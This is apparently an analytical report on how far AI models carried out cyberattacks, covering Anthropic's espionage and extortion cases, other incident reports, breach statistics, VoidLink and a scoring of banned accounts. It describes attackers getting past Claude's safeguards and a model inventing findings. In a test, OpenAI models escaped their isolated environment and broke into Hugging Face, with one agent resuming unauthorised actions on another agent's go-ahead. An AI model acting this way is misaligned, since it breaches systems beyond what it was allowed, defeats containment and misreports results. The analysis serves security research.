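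The low number of successes drew criticism as well. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a few successes among dozens of attempts undermine the claim that agents have dangerous new capabilities. However, a low success rate can still mean many successes for the amount of human labour involved. At a human share of 20 percent, attacks on 30 targets use as much human labour as six attacks without AI, assuming every attempt takes the same amount of work. Four successes would then match a conventional team that broke into four targets out of six. At a human share of 50 percent, they would match a team that broke into four out of 15, a much less impressive result. This response to the criticism therefore holds only if the human share was low.

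The failures also make Anthropic's account more believable. Seun Ajao, who lectures in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, suspected that the company had overstated the AI's autonomy, but he said that details such as the low success rate and the invented findings "ring true".

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the models would give attackers 90 percent of what they wanted while other users got flattery, obstruction and hallucinations, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. But the attackers got hallucinations too, and they had put considerable work into their framework. Tentler's doubt also became less plausible within months, when Claude Code solved security challenges in RAND's tests with almost no human help, although those were exercises and not defended networks.

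The lack of technical detail is a more serious problem. Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help defenders recognise an attack. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company for disclosing the campaign but wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI". She also wanted to know how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were.

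Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. That answers Beaumont's complaint for the organisations that received them. But indicators, whether private or public, can't verify the 80 to 90 percent figure, because a list of suspicious internet addresses doesn't show how long people worked. A count of human messages and tool calls at each stage, with times, for both successful and failed attempts, would help check it. Anthropic could probably publish that without helping attackers.

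Other critics pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. Heise quoted the security researcher Daniel Card as writing, "This Anthropic thing is a marketing stunt". *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* argues that AI companies sometimes promote their products by emphasising the harm those products can do. Anthropic does have something to gain, since its report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence, and Graham used the campaign to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

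However, the company admitted that attackers had got past its safeguards, that it took up to two weeks to notice, and that its model had invented results. These admissions count against reading the report as an advertisement, although saying that a model did the work of ten hackers also makes it sound capable. The conflict of interest is a good reason to ask how the company arrived at its figure, but it doesn't indicate whether the true figure is higher or lower.

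Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to use a private model, and suggested that this group wanted to be seen. If she is right, the group may have automated more of the work than was efficient to make a point. The campaign would then be a poor guide to how spies use AI when they want to stay hidden.

Live Science concluded that most experts thought the incident was equally significant whether Claude did 50 or 90 percent of the work. That is reasonable if the concern is that attacks are becoming easier to carry out, but wrong if the concern is scale, because an operator who does a tenth of the work can run five times as many campaigns as one who does half.

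### How the number spread

Journalists had two wordings from Anthropic to draw on. The full report applies the 80 to 90 percent figure to tactical work, while the announcement says that AI performed that share "of the campaign", which seems to include choosing targets. The Wall Street Journal wrote that 80 to 90 percent of the attack was automated, and Fortune (2025) wrote that AI had executed that share of the work. Help Net Security's headline, *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, gave only the top of the range.

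Some later accounts were wrong. Paganini (2025), in *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, said the percentage came from simulated operations by an AI system trained specifically for offensive tasks, but the campaign was real and Claude was a commercial product. Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) attributed "10-20% of the remaining work" to humans, which taken literally is 1 to 4 percent of the total. Technology Magazine (2026) was still printing "thousands of requests per second" in January, after that rate had been corrected.

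The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) described the figure fairly carefully in its letter inviting Anthropic to testify. It referred to the "tactical workload", attributed the figure to Anthropic's analysis and mentioned the invented findings. The discussion at the hearing was less careful. Representative Morgan Luttrell said that AI had reduced hundreds of attackers to two or three, a reduction of about a hundredfold, whereas Graham had estimated that one operator did the work of ten people.

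In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report brought the number to a much wider audience. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the attackers had automated 80 to 90 percent of "the effort involved in an intrusion", and attributed this to an AI developer's report. They usefully added that the capabilities were semi-autonomous and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. But Anthropic had used the word "effort" for its estimate of the human part, and the new wording suggests a measurement of labour that Anthropic never published. Bengio and colleagues also did not mention that Anthropic had given no unit or method.

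Later accounts sometimes left out these qualifications. A 2026 article on the House Committee on Homeland Security's website called the campaign "the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack". Klein had told CyberScoop in November 2025 that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", because it still needed a human operator.

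## Other incident reports, compared by how much humans did

Three months before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

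Anthropic has described the criminal's part in two ways. In August, it wrote that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take and how to word the demands. Claude also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to ask for. But in November, contrasting the spree with the espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that "humans were very much still in the loop, directing the operations".

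Both descriptions can be true if the criminal set the goals and could overrule Claude, while Claude worked out most of the details. The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods, but the file left Claude many choices. In Anthropic's simulated example of the criminal's instructions, Claude is to act immediately, without asking for confirmation, and move on to the next victim when it finishes with one. A person who works that way still directs the operation but leaves most decisions to Claude. The emphasis may also have changed because Anthropic presented the spree as a new development in August, but by November was using it as the baseline for something more autonomous.

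### Seven cases side by side

Four more cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Another comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reconstructs a campaign against company firewalls from files the attacker had left exposed online.

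The last case is a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face described the intrusion in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI, whose models carried it out, gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Case | Who acted | What people still did | Duration | Victims | Apparent skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
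| Extortion spree (GTG-2002) | One criminal | Set goals and preferred methods | About a month | At least 17 organisations | Unclear | Ransom demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 |
| Russian espionage (GTG-20006) | Suspected state spies | Made each targeting decision and refined workflows | Not given | More than 20 organisations targeted | High | Theft of government email, drone technology and identity records |
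| ShinyHunters (GTG-50014) | Suspected affiliates of a crime group | Set general goals and extorted victims | About 34 hours in one intrusion, three in another | More than 40 companies in the 34-hour case | Mixed | Theft of login tokens and customer data |
| Hunan group (GTG-10007) | Chinese-speaking team with two undergraduates | Built workflows and joined in break-ins | Not given | About 50 organisations targeted | Some training | Theft of personal data and discovery of new software flaws |
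| Hacktivist (GTG-50029) | One French speaker | Chose targets and directed agents | About a month | 42 targets, at least 14 entered | Unclear | 12 to 26 GB stolen and a site exposing individuals |
| Firewall campaign | One Russian speaker or a very small group | Ran tools and followed AI-written plans | 39 days | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | Low to medium | Credential theft from several organisations |
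| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI models under test | Nothing during the attack | Mostly one weekend | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services | No operator | Access to some internal data and credentials |

### What people kept doing

None of these reports gives the human share as a number. Anthropic comes closest, saying that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in the 34-hour theft by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts. Like the 80 to 90 percent figure for the espionage campaign, this description doesn't specify a unit of work.

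The number of targets limits how much time a human could have spent on each one. If the extortionist worked ten hours every day for a month, they had at most 18 hours per victim. The hacktivist would have had seven hours for each of the 42 targets, even if building a search engine for the stolen data took no time. One person running the firewall campaign would have had 39 minutes per device. However, a simple script can try common passwords on thousands of devices, so the 39 minutes are weak evidence of what AI contributed.

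The human share also varied between tasks within the same operation. In the Russian espionage case, a person made each targeting decision, and Claude then ran commands inside the victims' networks. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Other agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it if so. People mainly stepped in to refine these workflows. A count of targeting decisions would therefore put the human share at 100%, even though AI probably did most of the work when measured in hours.

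The Hunan group divided its work similarly. Thirteen agents collected material from websites on a schedule, and others looked for software flaws while the operators were away. People spent their time developing the workflows, using the results and taking part in break-ins.

Anthropic concludes that people have kept the tasks that matter most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they steal. The extortion spree is a partial exception, since Claude helped set the ransoms. These tasks take little time, so people can work very few of the hours an attack takes and still control its purpose.

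### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic judges uplift by how AI changed an operation's speed, scale and depth, but gives no units for them. Speed is close to campaign compression, and scale is roughly the number of victims. Depth seems to mean how far the attacker gets into each victim's systems.

The case of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates has the clearest figures for speed. One affiliate went from a single stolen developer token, which works like a password for software, to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. That time doesn't show how much AI sped up the attack, and a badly configured environment would have shortened it.

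In a separate intrusion, an affiliate took about 34 hours to collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies with their own space on a shared cloud service. The tokens apparently came from a single store of login sessions, after a software provider was breached. That breach also exposed the data of about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate's total averages one company every 51 minutes, but the companies were not broken into one by one. Anyone who breached that provider would have had many victims, with or without AI.

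Figures for scale also mix attempts with successes. The Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations and the Hunan group about 50, but neither figure counts only successful break-ins. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, or a third, whereas the 2025 espionage campaign succeeded against at most four of about 30, or 13 percent. The hacktivist's higher rate doesn't show that AI-assisted attacks became more effective, because the hacktivist went after political parties, media and think tanks, which are probably easier to break into than large technology companies and banks.

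AWS rated the scale and depth of the firewall campaign separately, and found it broad but shallow. It was shallow because the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward methods and moved on to easier targets when defences held. Even so, the attacker took complete credential databases from several organisations and tried to reach their backups, which often precedes a ransomware attack. A single uplift score for this campaign would average a large gain in scale with little or no gain in depth, and would hide the difference between them.

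### How skilled the operators were

Anthropic argues that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. If so, investigators need evidence other than the quality of the attack to judge the operator's skill, because that quality may come from the AI.

For the Hunan group, that evidence points to people with some training. Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates, in a team with several lines of work, while CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates running an automated operation for finding and exploiting software flaws. The two studied at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. One of the group's workflows found more than a dozen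 possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. That is impressive for students if the flaws were real, but it is not evidence about complete novices.

The hacktivist is harder to judge. Anthropic presents the campaign as an example of AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers, but doesn't say what this person could do before. The hacktivist's tools included a custom scanner and a search engine for tens of millions of records. A good programmer could have built both without AI, though probably not while also attacking 42 targets in the same month.

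AWS has better evidence of low skill because its investigators could read the attacker's notes, which recorded repeated failures. The AI wrote technically accurate plans, but the attacker struggled to adapt when a network differed from the plan and couldn't fix attacks that failed. On this evidence, AI lowered the skill required to get past poorly protected firewalls, but this attacker, who used AI mainly to write plans and tools, still lacked the skill to breach well-defended networks.

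The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates delegated more to the AI. According to Anthropic, such operators very often don't understand the systems they enter and let the AI find the valuable data. The affiliates still took more than a terabyte from one technology provider. This suggests that the skill an attack requires depends on how the attacker uses the AI as well as on the target, although these affiliates may have had years of criminal experience in other parts of the work.

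### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic warns that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", so the cases in which people did the least are not necessarily the most dangerous. Several of the most serious compromises in its 2026 report came from operations in which a human directed every step. The finding is important because Anthropic has itself drawn attention to AI's growing autonomy.

Some of the most autonomous work did little direct damage. The Hunan group's scheduled agents collected publicly accessible material. Another criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed. In the Russian espionage case, by contrast, a person chose each target, and the group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency and email from at least eight other organisations.

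The harm from an attack depends mostly on whose data it exposes and what the attacker does with it. The hacktivist published a service that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement, which puts those people at risk regardless of how much of the code Claude wrote. Attackers may also give their most valuable targets more personal attention, because they have more to lose from a mistake there. In that case, the human share would tend to be higher in the worst attacks.

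Autonomy can still increase the total harm from all attacks by increasing the number of victims, even if the harm to each victim stays the same. Anthropic argues that AI makes each attack cheaper and leaves the potential payoff about the same, so targets that were not worth the effort become worthwhile. Suppose an attack on a small firm brings in $2,000 on average and the attacker values their time at $30 an hour. Ignoring the cost of the AI, an attack that takes 100 hours loses $1,000, while one that takes 15 hours makes $1,550.

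Prioritizing incidents with a low human share would put the Hunan group's web collection above a hospital break-in that a criminal directed step by step. Incident reports should therefore record severity separately, based on the data lost, the services disrupted and the number of people affected.

### An intrusion that nobody ordered

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had driven an intrusion into its infrastructure "end to end". The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and had been trying to find the answers to a test of their hacking ability. The models had exploited software flaws to reach the internet from an isolated test environment. They then gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

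OpenAI described the behaviour in August as "dangerous actions that no human directed". During the intrusion, the human share was zero whether one counts hours, actions or decisions. At one decision point, an agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but it continued after another agent, rather than a person, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

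People did make decisions before the attack. Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, counts three in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*: building a system that could act autonomously, testing it with reduced constraints and failing to contain it. OpenAI's account supports much of this. The company ran the test without the safeguards of its public products and did not monitor the models' written reasoning. In late May, one of its teams had also seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not appreciate its significance. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

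These decisions matter for deciding who is responsible, but they don't belong in the human share of the labour. OpenAI can be responsible for the attack even though its staff did none of the attack's work. Stuxnet's makers spent their time preparing an attack they intended, whereas OpenAI's staff were preparing a test and would have done the same work if the models had stayed inside it. Counting the staff's hours would measure the effort of running the test.

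The other two measures don't work here either. Campaign compression requires an estimate of how long people would have taken, but nobody had planned this campaign. Operator skill required can't be measured because there was no operator. Leverage would be infinite, but such incidents are actually limited by how many tests developers run, how often models misbehave in them and how well developers contain the models. Anthropic's economic argument doesn't apply either, because the attack brought no benefit. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the correct answers, and the extra effort did not improve their scores.

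The attack's log is also a poor guide to how much work the attack would have taken a person. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents took 17,600 actions and that most of them failed. At one minute per action, a person would need about 293 hours to repeat them all. If only a tenth of the actions were useful, which is a guess, an expert who skipped the rest would need about 29 hours.

For unintended attacks, it would be more informative to measure how often models attempt them and how long people take to notice. OpenAI has published information on both. After the incident, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face had noticed by 16 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July.

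### What case reports leave out

AI probably acts more autonomously in published cases than in typical attacks, because an attack in which AI did nearly everything makes a more interesting report than one in which a criminal asked it for help with a script.

The way investigators find cases introduces another bias. AWS learned so much about the firewall campaign because the attacker left plans, credentials and victims' data unencrypted on a public server. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also exposed parts of their infrastructure. Careful attackers are less likely to make such mistakes, so the published cases may make attackers who use AI look less competent than they are. Some attackers also use API keys stolen from paying customers, which makes their activity look like the customers'.

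The cases may also lag behind the technology, since the September 2026 report describes what attackers did with models weaker than the best that existed at the time. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and says that safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The absence could mean that the safeguards worked or that attackers went unnoticed.

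Some attackers use several companies' models, so no single developer sees the whole attack. The attacker in the firewall campaign used at least two commercial AI services. Between December 2025 and February 2026, another attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped investigate the part of the campaign aimed at a water utility. Investigators could see that the attacker had used both companies' models because another firm, Gambit Security, had recovered a large collection of material from the attacks.

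Seeing only part of an attack can make an estimate of the human share too high or too low. Suppose an attack would take a person 100 hours by hand, and Claude does 40 hours' worth of the work, another model does 40 and the attacker does 20. The true human share is 20 percent. If Anthropic assumed that people did everything outside Claude, it would estimate 60 percent. If it counted only the work it could see, perhaps Claude's 40 hours and five of the attacker's, it would estimate 11 percent.

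Victims see a different part of the attack. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events but could not tell from them which model was involved. It also did not know that the attack had begun as another company's test, and OpenAI's records were needed to establish this.

None of these reports compares the attacks with what the attackers would have done without AI. Anthropic writes that, a year earlier, similar campaigns would have required many skilled operators, and AWS writes that its attacker would have needed a larger and more skilled team. These are informed judgements, but neither company tested them. Anthropic also says that the attacks relied on methods such as phishing and stolen credentials, which criminals used successfully long before they had AI. Counting one group's victims per month before and after it adopted AI would give a rough comparison, though the group might have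 gained members or found easier targets in the meantime.

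## Statistics on the speed and number of attacks

If AI is speeding up attacks in general, and not only in the cases that developers choose to publish, signs of it should appear in the statistics of companies that investigate break-ins. These companies publish three timing measures, and their newest annual reports cover 2025.

Breakout time is how long an attacker takes to move from the first system they access in a network to another system inside it. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal intrusions had an average breakout time of 29 minutes, "a 65% increase in speed from 2024". That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024, so the time fell by 40 percent. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

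Dwell time is the time between an attacker's entry and its detection. Kutscher reports a median of 14 days across Mandiant's investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

Time to exploit is the time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first known use in an attack. Mandiant estimates that it averages minus seven days, which Kutscher takes to mean that attackers routinely use flaws before a patch exists.

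| Measure | Starts | Ends | 2025 figure | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | First access | Move to another system | 29 minutes (average) | Down from about 48 minutes |
| Dwell time | First access | Detection | 14 days (median) | Up from 11 days |
| Time to exploit | Disclosure of a flaw | First known use | −7 days (estimated mean) | Down |

### Why these are not campaign compression

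Each measure covers only part of a campaign. Breakout time leaves out choosing a target, preparing tools, getting in, and everything after the first lateral move. In a campaign that takes 100 hours, cutting breakout time from 48 minutes to 29 shortens it by 0.3 percent.

The statistics also lack a comparison with attacks made without AI. Even for that one step, the fall in breakout time would show AI's effect only if no attackers had used AI in 2024, all of them had in 2025, and nothing else had changed. But criminal practice did change. Kutscher reports that 30 percent of ransomware intrusions in 2025 began with an earlier compromise, up from 15 percent in 2024. Access sellers increasingly install the buyers' tools in advance, so a buyer can start moving through the network almost at once, with or without AI.

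Dwell time is even harder to interpret, because AI could shorten it by helping attackers finish sooner or lengthen it by helping them hide. It also depends on the defenders. Victims found the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43 percent the year before. Ransomware gangs also shorten dwell time, because they reveal the break-in when they demand a ransom.

The longer trend shows that dwell time would be a misleading measure of AI's effect. According to Fixed Intel, a security news site, Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, before agents could run most of an intrusion. It has risen since, and Mandiant (2026) attributes the latest rise to the number of long-hidden intrusions it worked on. The median can therefore rise with a change in the mix of cases, even if no type of attack became slower.

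A few extreme cases can produce a negative mean time to exploit. If attackers used nine flaws three days after disclosure and a tenth 97 days before, the mean would be minus seven days. However, CrowdStrike's data provide some evidence of a wider shift, as it counted 42 percent more previously unknown flaws that attackers used before public disclosure. Neither the mean nor CrowdStrike's count shows whether attackers found the flaws with AI.

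CrowdStrike publishes one statistic about AI but describes it in two ways. Its press release says "AI-enabled attacks" rose 89 percent, while its executive summary refers to attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". Under the second description, an attack that didn't use AI might still count because the group behind it uses AI elsewhere. The number could then rise just because CrowdStrike learned that more groups use AI.

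Most of these figures come from companies that sell defences, and a 27-second breakout gives customers a reason to buy automated protection. The figures may still be accurate, and Mandiant's conclusion that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025 does not obviously help it sell products. But companies choose which statistics to publish and emphasise, and outsiders can't check them without the underlying cases.

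### VoidLink and the 30-week plan

Investigators rarely have a record of how long an attacker's work would have taken without AI. An exception is VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux cloud servers that the security company Check Point discovered in December 2025. Check Point Research first thought it was the work of several highly skilled developers. After the developer accidentally exposed source code and planning documents, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that AI had written almost all of the malware, probably under one person's direction.

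The earliest planning document, dated 27 November 2025, sets out 20 weeks of work for three teams, and other material describes a 30-week project. A test file from 4 December, one week later, shows that the malware already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Dividing the planned time by the actual time gives a speed-up of 20 or 30. The apparent saving in labour is larger. If each team had three members, which is a guess, the 20-week plan would require 180 person-weeks, compared with one week for a single developer.

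However, the plan is weak evidence of how long the work would have taken without AI, because AI also wrote the plan, and no human team had agreed to the schedule or tried to meet it. The estimate also compares the complete plan with a first working version, and Check Point saw further components appear later. If the December version covered a quarter of the planned work, the speed-up would fall from 20 times to 5 times. The developer also seems to have started from a small existing codebase, which would have saved a human team time as well.

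Without AI, a lone developer would probably not have attempted a project for three teams. They might have written something simpler, adapted free tools or bought malware. Uplift depends on how much worse those alternatives would have been, and the planning documents contain no information about that.

Check Point's researchers tested part of their account by giving the recovered documents to an AI model in the same programming environment. The model quickly produced code similar to VoidLink's, which makes it more believable that AI wrote the malware from the plan. To measure how much AI sped up the work, the researchers would also have had to time developers working from the same plan without AI.

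Even an accurate figure would apply only to development. Suppose preparing malicious code takes 36 percent of a campaign's time, the same as its share of resources in Rodriguez and colleagues' sample. Making that work 20 or 30 times faster would then make the whole campaign only about 1.5 times faster, compared with 1.4 times if the work were 5 times faster. The uncertainty in the plan therefore matters very little for judging a whole campaign, though it matters a great deal for judging VoidLink. Breakout time and dwell time would not reflect any of the saving, because both are measured from when the attacker gets in.

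### Has the number of attacks risen?

If attacks need less human labour, there should be more of them. In the earlier 100-hour example, the same attackers could make up to 6.7 times as many attempts. Some real attacks already seem to need very little human work. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and gave only rudimentary instructions, and an AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

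For most of 2026, though, British officials saw no such increase. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported about as many nationally significant incidents in April as in the previous October. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws found, Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

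Three weeks later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were combining software for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to the statement, quoted in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, this is mainly throughput uplift.

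The two November statements may not conflict, since AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays the same. If a gang that makes 50 attacks a month starts using an agent for all of them, AI-assisted attacks rise by 50 a month and the total doesn't change. The coverage of the NCSC's statement includes no count of AI-assisted attacks or of all attacks, so it is better evidence that attackers have changed their methods than that they are attacking more often.

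Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). Earlier figures in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) allow a comparison of daily rates.

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
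|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 (12 months) | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The October rate was about five times September's and eight times the average from April to August. These counts exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number of breaches was probably higher.

However, the reports could have increased faster than the attacks. One breach at a shared supplier can lead many customers to file reports, much as the 34-hour theft described earlier affected more than 40 companies. News of other breaches may also prompt companies to check their systems and find older breaches of their own. Agentic attacks generate a lot of activity that defenders can see, according to the NCSC, so victims may notice a larger proportion of them. But a change in Japanese reporting probably does not explain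 the whole increase, because Sim and Teo (2026), in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, describe a wave of attacks on both Japan and South Korea.

AI may also have increased attacks on Japan by removing a language barrier, which is a separate effect from reducing the hours an attack takes. According to News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, the language once made Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers. Some of the increase could therefore be attacks that would otherwise have hit other countries, in which case Japanese figures would overstate the global rise.

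The spread of ready-made attack software explains a fivefold increase in one month better than a fall in the human share does, and the NCSC dates that spread to the same period. AI agents had been carrying out intrusions for more than a year by October 2026, so a fall in the human share would probably have had a more gradual effect.

*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 companies, which suggests that the increase was international but uneven. Most of the companies reported more breaches in October, and many put the rise at 30 to 100 percent. The consultancy Kroll recorded 72 percent more than a year earlier, and Booz Allen Hamilton 27 percent. Sygnia, an Israeli company, saw attacks triple. But the security firms Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as the year before.

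When responders are busy, counts of requests for help can overstate the number of victims, because a victim turned away by one company will call another. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. If half of 100 victims have to call a second company, the industry receives 150 requests. Counts of incidents that companies handled can understate the number of victims, because they stop rising once staff have no time left.

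More incidents also don't necessarily mean proportionately more harm. Rapid7's total rose 41 percent, but the number of severe incidents stayed level, as one would expect if AI mostly made simple attacks easier. In Japan, six of the 2,094 breaches reported since April each exposed data on more than 10 million people. Those six account for at least 23 percent of the 260 million people affected, a total that counts people once for each breach that exposed their data.

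Criminals may also have limited capacity. Sygnia's chief executive said that when a victim tried to pay a ransomware gang, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is only one anecdote, but it shows why cutting the labour of breaking in may not increase completed extortions by the same factor, since someone still has to handle the payments.

### When speed matters to defenders

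A faster attack helps the attacker only if it finishes before the defenders can detect and stop it. Suppose a theft takes ten hours from entry without AI, and the defenders need two hours to detect and stop it. At a compression of 4, the theft takes two and a half hours and they can still stop it, but at a compression of 6 it takes an hour and 40 minutes and they are too late. Once compression exceeds 5, further speed makes little difference to whether the theft succeeds. If the defenders need two weeks, the theft succeeds even without AI.

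Faster attacks leave defenders less time to respond only if the time saved comes after entry. VoidLink's developer may have saved months of preparation without giving any victim less time to respond. In half of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the attackers went undetected for 14 days or more, so speed was not the main problem in many of them.

An attack's speed matters most to defenders who already respond fairly quickly. Suppose an intrusion sets off an alert at 6pm and nobody reads it until 9am. A three-hour intrusion, like the cloud takeover described earlier, would have ended 12 hours before anyone looked, while a 34-hour one would still have 19 hours to go. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike investigated, data theft began within four minutes of entry, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). A person is unlikely to react that quickly,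 but stopping a theft partway through can still limit the loss.

Defenders could automate their response, but mistakes have worse consequences for them than for attackers. An attacker can usually try again if an agent misjudges a system, whereas a defender's agent can cause a crisis by wrongly shutting down a hospital's records. David Chismon, one of the officials behind the NCSC's November statement, had warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

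Persistent attackers can hurt defenders even when each attempt is slow. If defenders stop 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting in at least once. Attempts are rarely independent, though, because an agent can learn from its failures and defenders can block an attacker they have already noticed.

Defenders are in a similar race to patch flaws before attackers break in. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and put fewer systems on the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Patching within hours works against attackers who wait for a flaw to become public, but not against those who use it before a patch exists. Taking a system off the internet stops attackers from reaching it directly from there, however fast they work.

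## Operator skill in a developer's records of banned accounts

Breach statistics contain very little about attackers' skill. AI developers have better evidence because they have records of what attackers asked their models to do. Guru and colleagues used such records to study 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

The study did not measure whether attacks succeeded or how much skill they required, though some of its results suggest that skill no longer matters much. Some readers drew that conclusion, including Help Net Security in *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

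### How Anthropic scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It included only the banned accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. It summarised each account's activity, then matched the techniques in the summary to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

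The records average 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. Each observation therefore seems to mean that an account used a technique, regardless of how often. If so, the data measure the variety of an attacker's requests but not the amount of work Claude did.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About two thirds (560) used it to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move from one machine to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement).

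Anthropic also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components:

| Component | Points | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and the riskiness of the interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

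Claude itself grades technical sophistication from the account's prompts and use of tools. The grade covers the operator's skill, the expertise the work requires, how customised the tools are and the depth of the capability. It therefore combines the person's ability with the task's difficulty, which a study of required skill has to keep separate.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues add the components to avoid this. In one of their examples, an actor openly intends harm and builds working malware with Claude, but has no known victim. Suppose this actor gets 25 points for threat, 28 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying the scores gives zero, but adding them gives 53, above the study's average of 46.8. A developer trying to catch attackers before they strike would want that account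 near the top of its list.

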